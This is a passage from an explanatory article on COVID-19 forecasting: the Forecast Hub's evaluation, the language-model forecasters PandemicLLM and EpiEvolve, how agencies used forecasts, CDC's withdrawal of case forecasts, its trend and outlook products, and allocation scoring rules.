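The newest data could also mislead. On 19 February 2025, the available sequences from outside California showed a clade called 25A jumping from under 25% to 50% in a week, but fuller data later showed a gradual rise. In the three states that the evaluation examined closely, models also tended to do worse early in the spread of 25A, when a warning would have been most useful, than once it was common. The Hub added 25A to its list only on 5 February, which gave forecasters who relied on the list about four weeks' notice before the clade became dominant at the beginning of March. The Hub doesn't ask teams to predict clades that have not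 yet appeared.

### Language models as forecasters

Written reports of a variant, a new policy or a vaccination campaign often appear before the effects show up in case counts. PandemicLLM, which Hongru Du and colleagues published in 2025, uses a large language model to combine such text with numerical data. Its input for each state and week includes recent trends, vaccination rates, descriptions of policies and reports on variants. It predicts the trend in hospitalizations as one of five classes: substantial decrease, moderate decrease, stable, moderate increase or substantial increase.

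A model of this kind does not change after training unless someone retrains it. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a system that adapts without retraining. They trained their own version of PandemicLLM on data up to the end of May 2021, starting from Qwen3, an openly available language model. After that, they changed only the text the model received with each question.

After each week's outcomes arrive, EpiEvolve stores every forecast with its result and a one-sentence comment on what went right or wrong. Every four weeks, it condenses repeated comments into rules. For a new forecast, it retrieves the eight stored cases that most resemble the current situation, and it halves the score of any case from before the latest detected shift. It detects a shift when a new variant becomes dominant, or when the average error is more than two standard deviations above its level in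 the training period.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with Florida in the week of 13 June 2022, when the BA.5 variant was spreading. Hospitalizations had been stable in four of the previous five weeks, and the unaided model predicted stability. EpiEvolve retrieved, among other cases, a rise in Florida when an earlier variant arrived and a recent rise in neighboring Georgia. It also applied a rule that predicted a moderate increase when a variant was emerging, hospitalizations had been stable for at least two of the last five weeks, and fewer than 75% of people were vaccinated. The rule had been right in 10 of 14 earlier weeks. EpiEvolve correctly predicted a moderate increase, which brought the rule's record to 11 of 15.

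The full test covered 50 states over 81 weeks, from June 2021 to December 2022. The table shows the share of trend classes each method got right.

| Variant period | Hub ensemble, converted | PandemicLLM | EpiEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 0.393 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Omicron BA.1 | 0.458 | 0.713 | 0.751 |
| BA.2 | 0.469 | 0.642 | 0.687 |
| BA.5 | 0.139 | 0.431 | 0.563 |
| BQ.1 | 0.165 | 0.456 | 0.582 |
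| Whole period | 0.325 | 0.561 | 0.629 |

Overall, EpiEvolve made about 275 more correct forecasts than PandemicLLM out of 4,050, and the gain was largest in the last two periods, which were furthest from the training data. Retraining PandemicLLM on new data as it came in gave an accuracy of only 0.566. EpiEvolve recovered from a change of variant in two weeks on average, compared with five for PandemicLLM, though there were only four such changes. Lu and colleagues count a method as recovered when its weekly accuracy first reaches its own average for the later part of the new variant's period, so PandemicLLM took longer to reach a lower accuracy.

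The two-week recovery depends on quick feedback. The forecasts were for the following week, and the test provided the true class as soon as all of a week's forecasts had been made. With four-week forecasts, the first feedback would come much later, and in practice the hospital figures that determine the classes are incomplete at first.

The comparison with the Hub ensemble says little about which forecasts were better. The ensemble gave 23 quantiles for the number of admissions, not a trend class. Lu and colleagues assigned each quantile to one of the five classes and took the most common class as the ensemble's answer. Suppose the quantiles for one state fall into the classes like this:

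| Substantial decrease | Moderate decrease | Stable | Moderate increase | Substantial increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The median (the 12th quantile) is in the stable class, but the conversion classifies the forecast as a substantial increase. The two outer classes are unbounded, so they contain all the extreme quantiles of a wide forecast. The Hub's quantile levels are also closer together at the extremes, so the conversion gives the tails more weight than their probability warrants. It can therefore assign an ensemble forecast to an extreme class even when the forecast's width accurately reflects the uncertainty.

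The results suggest that something like this happened. Always answering "stable" would have been right in 29% of cases, only slightly less than the converted ensemble's 32.5%. In the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods, the ensemble's accuracy was below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. Using the class of the median forecast would have been a simple way to check how much of the low accuracy came from the conversion.

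The language models may also have had better information. Lu and colleagues state that the inputs contained only what was available before each forecast, but they don't name any archived data versions. If they took past hospital figures from a later file, those figures included corrections that the ensemble's teams did not have. Qwen3 was released in 2025, so even with future data left out of the inputs, its training text probably included accounts of how the BA.5 and BQ.1 waves had gone.

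The gap between PandemicLLM and EpiEvolve is better evidence, because both used the same trained model and the same inputs. Some of the gap may still come from tuning, since Lu and colleagues tried several settings on the test period and published the best. The other settings kept most of the gain, with accuracy between 0.612 and 0.625. Without the written comments and the rules based on them, accuracy fell to 0.591, which suggests that retrieving similar past cases accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

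## How public-health agencies use the forecasts

A more accurate forecast helps a health department only if it improves a decision. According to CDC's account of the pandemic, case forecasts helped officials follow the epidemic, decide when and how strictly to impose restrictions, and distribute medical resources. Forecasts of hospital admissions helped health systems plan equipment purchases, elective surgery and extra staffing. The account does not name a hospital or government that acted on a forecast.

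### What each decision needs from a forecast

The horizons in this table are rough, because lead times vary from place to place.

| Decision | Useful horizon | What the forecast has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the public | 1–2 weeks | Whether cases will rise or fall |
| Postponing surgery | About 1 week | The chance that one hospital runs out of beds |
| Adding staff | 1–3 weeks | The upper end of likely demand |
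| Ordering supplies | Several weeks | The upper end of total demand over the period |
| Imposing restrictions | 3 weeks or more | What would happen without them |

Forecasts are hardest to use for decisions about restrictions. Because a new policy takes about two weeks to affect case counts, a government needs to know where cases would be in three or four weeks, when case forecasts were least reliable. It also needs a forecast that is conditional on its policy. If forecasters expect the government to act and lower their forecast accordingly, the government could mistake the low forecast for a reason not to act.

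A hospital can postpone surgery at short notice and resume it a week later, so a one-week forecast may be enough. But the forecast has to be local, because a state total does not show which hospital will fill up. In the winter of 2024–25, England's official forecasts of trend direction in local health areas were about as good as guessing.

For staffing, the upper quantiles of the forecast matter more than the median. Suppose a hospital thinks that being one nurse short does four times as much harm as having one too many. The best staffing level is then the 0.8 quantile of demand, which demand has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding. If the hospital would need 50 nurses at the median forecast and 65 at the 0.8 quantile, it should plan for 65. If the forecast's intervals are too narrow, the hospital will be short of staff too often, even when the median is accurate.

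### What is known about actual use

According to *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19*, the evidence on how useful such projects were to decision-makers is limited and largely anecdotal. One of its clearer US examples is the Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, whose longer-term projections directly informed the federal vaccine advisory committee's recommendations on several occasions.

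Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) cite other cases in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. Researchers at the University of Texas used models to help plan resources and care sites within the state, and to inform local guidelines on masks, travel, dining and shopping. Another group built forecasts into tools for moving ventilators and intensive-care capacity between states, and recommended vaccine trial sites to a major sponsor. Gerding and colleagues found no evaluations in the work they reviewed that explicitly connected a forecast's score with how people had used the forecast.

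Other agencies received or published forecasts, but that does not show how anyone used them. The UK Health Security Agency sent its 14-day forecasts to health officials and hospital managers every week, and New Zealand's modelers sent 15 reports to their health authorities in 2025. The California Department of Public Health's *Modeling Communicable Diseases to Inform State and Local Response* describes CalCAT, a public tool that combines several models' estimates for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. A team at the department regularly reviews the models.

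In late 2021, Germany tied its COVID-19 restrictions to the first published hospitalization figure rather than to a forecast, even though the Robert Koch Institute was also estimating how far revisions would raise that figure.

The broadest study of users is *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, by Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026). The researchers surveyed 143 people across 46 countries, 105 of whom reported taking part in COVID-19 policy discussions. They also interviewed 13 people and analyzed 11 of the interviews.

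Interviewees described how three countries used forecasts. Iceland's health authorities had no modelers of their own and relied on a university team. A senior official said the team's projections helped justify a rapid expansion of intensive care and informed public-health rules. In Malawi, forecasts guided where to put treatment centers and which townships to support during lockdowns. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to adjust where ambulances went.

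The survey also suggests that many officials wanted information that weekly forecasts do not provide. Modelers most often gave them projections of an intervention's effect (mentioned by 65% of respondents), the epidemic's peak (64%) and the share of people infected (62%). Estimating an intervention's effect requires comparing scenarios, and a peak is often more than four weeks away. Christen and colleagues use "forecast" broadly to include such projections, so their results do not measure the use of one- to four-week forecasts alone.

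In high-income countries, 72% of respondents valued an explicit statement of uncertainty, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. In the two poorer groups, 47% said that colleagues did not understand the modeling method. In high-income countries, 3% said so, or about one of the 33 respondents. The interviews suggest that officials judged a forecast partly by whether they knew and trusted the people who made it.

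These figures are approximate. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and a modeling conference, which probably attracted people already interested in models, and they asked about events from several years earlier.

*Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* reports interviews with decision-makers from several sectors about the first year of the pandemic. Many liked being able to see trends and compare policies, but few models covered their own area, and they worried that results changed too much with the assumptions. Communication between practitioners and modelers was already a problem before COVID-19. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 US public-health practitioners, in which 18 used models in their work but only eight were in direct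 contact with the people who made them.

### The withdrawal of US case forecasts

The US Forecast Hub chose a four-week horizon for cases in July 2020, partly because its organizers had used that horizon for influenza. After a first evaluation in late August 2021, it cut the horizon of its official case ensemble to two weeks on 6 September. On 27 September it cut the case horizon to one week and limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days, but kept the four-week horizon for deaths.

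Reich and colleagues, who included the Hub's leaders, explained the decision publicly. They had not set a criterion in advance, but chose an informal rule after looking at the ensemble's record. They considered a forecast reliable enough to publish if its 95% intervals never covered fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they withdrew had failed this test. Because very wide intervals would pass it, they also checked whether the ensemble reliably beat the baseline on WIS.

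The rule can be lenient, since a forecast whose coverage fell below 50% in six weeks out of seven would still pass if the better week came in the middle. It is also slow. The Hub can score the fourth bad four-week forecast in a row only seven weeks after making the first, and a fast wave may have peaked by then. The rule is therefore better suited to deciding whether to publish a type of forecast at all than to stopping publication at the start of a wave.

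The Hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research and stored them separately. Reich and colleagues said they would reconsider if they saw strong evidence that models had become better at predicting rapid change. That evidence would probably have to cover both the rise and the fall of another wave, since good scores over a few quiet months would not be enough.

CDC decided for itself what to publish, using criteria that changed over time. It could show one week of case forecasts in some weeks and four in others. Lopez and colleagues write that CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because coverage had repeatedly been low during surges.

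In a public notice on 26 January 2022, CDC wrote that recent case forecasts had shown "low reliability" because too many reported counts had fallen outside the forecast intervals at every horizon from one to four weeks. It would keep collecting and analyzing the forecasts but would not summarize them until their performance had improved for a sustained period. CDC never resumed the summaries. It still offered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the same notice, but warned against relying on ensembles for decisions about whether or when trends would change rapidly.

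### Whether to publish a forecast that fails at turning points

A forecast can look reliable over a year and still lead to bad decisions when cases are rising. Suppose a hospital postpones surgery whenever the chance of running out of beds is above 20%. The forecast gives a 10% chance every week, so the hospital never postpones surgery. But the true chance is 40% when cases are rising and 5% otherwise. If cases rise in one week out of seven, the average is exactly 10%, so the forecast would look reliable over the whole year, even though the hospital should have postponed surgery in every week when cases were rising.

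Reich and colleagues felt a conflict between researching how predictable the epidemic was and providing results that officials and the public were already relying on.

The main argument for continuing to publish forecasts is that officials must form expectations about an uncertain future with or without them. Without a published forecast, they may assume that cases will stay level or extend the latest trend by eye. Those guesses may be worse than the published forecast, and nobody scores them. Up to September 2021, the Hub's ensemble was more accurate on average than assuming level cases at every horizon. The British tournament of that summer showed that people reading the news also missed the turning points.

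As a compromise, CDC published the forecasts with a warning against relying on them to predict rapid changes, rather than withdrawing them. The warning ruled out some of the most important uses, because decisions about restrictions and surge staffing depend heavily on whether a rapid change is coming. Forecasts are more accurate in steady periods, but the latest count is often a good guide then too.

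Wider intervals would have been another option. Reich and colleagues were starting to test corrections based on the ensemble's past errors, but feared that the intervals might become too wide to be useful. How wide is too wide depends on the decision. An interval from half to three times the current case count is little help with next month's staff schedule, but it gives a hospital reason to keep its reserve beds.

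The Hub had good reason to stop publishing uncorrected three- and four-week case forecasts. Their 95% intervals were misleading when users most needed them, and the Hub had no tested way to correct them. The reasons for withdrawing one-week forecasts were weaker in September, but the failure of those forecasts early in the Omicron wave largely justified withdrawing them too. Lopez and colleagues advise anyone who uses case forecasts to consult a broad set of other indicators.

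### What CDC publishes now

CDC now publishes three main products for COVID-19 that look at different time spans.

| Product | What it estimates | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecasts | Hospital admissions and the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 | The current week and up to three more |
| Epidemic trends | The probability that infections are growing | Now |
| Outlooks | The size and timing of a seasonal peak, partly from scenarios | Several months |

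CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* says the ensemble forecasts help decision-makers anticipate the burden on health care and prepare for surges. Forecasts of emergency visits and hospital admissions can point in different directions, because admissions tend to follow visits by one or two weeks. An expected rise in visits alongside an expected fall in admissions may be the first sign of a new wave. CDC also cautions that individual models can outperform the ensemble, especially when it combines only a few models, as the emergency-visit ensemble does.

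All these products depend on federal staff and data. In October 2025, a government shutdown interrupted CDC's public reporting for at least two weeks. In the meantime, Rivers compiled figures state by state in *Outbreak Outlook*. She also reported layoffs in the Inform Division of CDC's forecasting center, which she had helped to start.

### Epidemic trends and the local tool of October 2026

The trend estimates show whether infections are growing, based on the reproduction number *R*. CDC calculates the probability that *R* is above 1 and translates it into a category:

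| Probability that infections are growing | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Growing |
| 75–90% | Likely growing |
| 25–75% | Not changing |
| 10–25% | Likely declining |
| Below 10% | Declining |

The label "not changing" is misleading because it also covers places where the direction of change is uncertain. Suppose *R* is estimated at 1.02 in one area, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and at 1.15 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the first area has a 98% chance of growth and is labeled "growing", while the second has a 73% chance and is labeled "not changing". Yet the central estimates imply growth of about 5% a week in the first area and 40% in the second, using CDC's average of 2.9 days between infections.

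A trend does not show how much disease there is. ACCIDDA's *CDC Epidemic Trends and Rt snapshots for AZ, CO, NM, and UT* reported in April 2026 that COVID-19 was likely growing in Colorado, but that it accounted for a very low share of emergency visits there. That evidence alone would not justify adding hospital staff.

CDC began publishing local trends as well as state and national ones in June 2026, according to its description of the method. Each local area is one or more neighboring counties that largely share hospital care. CDC launched a website with these estimates in early October. *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) gives an example from Missouri, where the probability that COVID-19 was growing was 84% for the state and 78% for a group of six counties around Columbia. Both counted as "likely growing".

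The method starts from daily emergency department visits. CDC fits a smooth curve that accounts for several effects at once:

log(expected COVID-19 visits) = log(visits for other causes) + local level + weekday effect + smooth trend + reporting-delay effect

Including visits for other causes keeps a hospital that joins or leaves the reporting system from looking like a change in the epidemic. The model then produces an estimate in four steps:

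1. It estimates how many recent visits are still missing from the data.
2. It forecasts visits for the next two weeks.
3. It moves the whole series back by the average time from infection to visit, to approximate infections.
4. It applies the renewal equation to get *R*.

Local numbers are small, so the model also uses data from nearby areas and gives more weight to those that share many commuters with the local area. Growth in a city therefore raises the estimate for a neighboring rural area before patients appear there. This can give earlier warning, but it can also suggest growth in a place the wave never reaches.

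The average delay from infection to an emergency visit is about eight days in CDC's figures, roughly four before symptoms and four after. Most people infected today have not yet visited a hospital, so an estimate of today's infections depends on the forecast in step 2. The estimate therefore has some of the same trouble with turning points as a forecast does. It also assumes that a steady share of infected people go to an emergency department, which a milder variant could change. CDC plans to add a note to the website when it suspects such a change.

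WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's claim that its new tool identifies outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than "earlier approaches" at the state level, and up to a week and a half earlier locally. CDC's description of the method does not define those approaches or include a test of the claim. It does report that the new model predicted emergency visits one week ahead at least as well as the previous model in the 2024–25 season, but that does not show that it identifies peaks earlier.

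Part of the claimed lead may come simply from looking at infections instead of hospital data. Infections peak about eight days before emergency visits, which peak one or two weeks before admissions, for a total of two to three weeks. If "earlier approaches" means waiting for admissions to peak, the claim is plausible, but we would learn little about the new model from it. If it means CDC's previous estimates of *R*, the lead would be a remarkable improvement and would need evidence from several waves.

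There is some evidence that trend categories are useful. In 2024, CDC and New Mexico's health department found that the categories gave an early sign of rising COVID-19 transmission, and that they later confirmed that a fall in emergency visits reflected a real decline. The study tested an earlier model over one summer. "Identifying a peak" here means recognizing that infections have stopped growing, not predicting the date of the peak weeks in advance.

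### Outlooks for a whole season

Decisions about vaccine campaigns or reserve capacity have to be made months before a wave, too early for a weekly forecast to help. CDC therefore publishes an outlook before the autumn and winter season. In 2026 it also published the *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook*, which combines past trends, expert opinion and scenario modeling.

The scenarios come from a compartmental model in which people become susceptible again as their immunity wanes. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* explains that protection against the same variant starts at 100% after an infection or vaccination and falls to 40%. If a new variant escapes 20% of that immunity, protection against it starts at 80% and falls to 32%. The model divides people by age, vaccination and risk of severe disease, and allows for two seasonal peaks a year.

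For 2026–27, CDC modeled one scenario without a new immune-evading variant and one in which such a variant arrives in the autumn. In each simulation of the variant scenario, the number of people exposed from outside peaks on a random day between 16 September and 15 December. The variant resembles those of winter 2024–25, except that the risk of hospitalization is up to 30% lower. CDC does not have to predict whether a variant will emerge, but hospital managers still have to judge which scenario is more likely.

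CDC checked its August 2025 outlook in its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. It had expected the combined peak of hospitalizations for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous winter's, and its experts put the chance of this at about 80%. The peak was 16.6 per 100,000 people, 15% lower than the previous winter's 19.5, so the outlook was right.

CDC expected COVID-19 hospitalizations to peak at a level similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 per 100,000, but they peaked at only 2.0. In December, a few weeks before the peak, CDC still expected a level similar to the previous winter's. Influenza caused most of the hospitalizations, so the large error for COVID-19 had little effect on the total. The forecast would therefore have worked well for planning general beds, but a planner who used it to order COVID-19 drugs could have bought twice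 as many as necessary.

The scenario model predicted the timing of the peak well, with a median date of 10 January 2026, about a week after the actual peak. It overestimated the size of the peak, even though the milder scenario had correctly assumed that no variant with strong immune escape would spread widely. CDC suggests that the large summer wave had left more people immune, that infections had become less severe, or that hospitals tested and reported less. These explanations are hard to separate, and if hospitals did test and report less, part of the error was in the data.

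### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

No score shows how much any of these products helped. WIS measures how close a forecast was to the outcome, but a closer forecast does not always lead to a better decision. Gerding and colleagues propose a score for one decision, how to divide a limited supply among several places.

Suppose an authority has a fixed number of beds to divide among several places, and it wants to minimize the total unmet need expected under the forecast. The best division makes the chance of a shortage the same everywhere, because if an extra bed were more likely to be needed in one place than in another, moving a bed there would reduce the expected shortage.

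Once the need is known, the allocation score is

Σ max(0, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − max(0, Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *K*)

The first part is the unmet need that resulted, and the second is the unmet need that was unavoidable with *K* beds. A score of zero means that perfect foresight would not have reduced the unmet need.

In an invented example, 100 beds are available for two towns that turn out to need 30 and 90, so at least 20 patients will go without. Two forecasts use the exponential distribution, a very spread-out curve for which the best way to divide the beds is in proportion to the towns' mean forecasts.

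| | East | West | Patients without a bed | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual need | 30 | 90 | – | – |
| Forecast A, mean need | 50 | 75 | – | – |
| Beds sent under forecast A | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Forecast B, mean need | 15 | 45 | – | – |
| Beds sent under forecast B | 25 | 75 | 20 | 0 |

Forecast B predicts only half of each town's need, and its average WIS is worse, about 23 compared with 16 for forecast A if the score uses many intervals. But it correctly predicts that West needs three times as many beds as East, so it leads to a perfect division of the beds. Dividing them by forecast A leaves ten idle in East while West is short.

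The scores also depend on the number of beds available. Both forecasts would score zero with 20 beds, because every bed would be used wherever it went, and with 300 beds, because both towns would have enough. Gerding and colleagues therefore also define a version that combines scores over a range of supplies, for use when the supply is unknown.

One study ranked models by how well their forecasts of US hospital admissions would have guided the allocation of limited supplies before and during the Omicron wave, which peaked in January 2022. This ranking could differ substantially from the ranking by weighted interval score (WIS). The allocations were hypothetical, and the study assumed that an unmet need does the same harm everywhere, that moving supplies costs nothing and that the supplies do not affect how many people fall ill. The last assumption is reasonable for beds or ventilators but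 not for vaccines.

The allocation score also treats the total supply as fixed. In the example, forecast B implies that the towns will need about 60 beds in total, so an authority relying on it would probably not try to find more than the 100 it has. Forecast A implies 125, close to the actual 120. A is the better forecast for deciding how many beds to provide, and WIS ranks it first.
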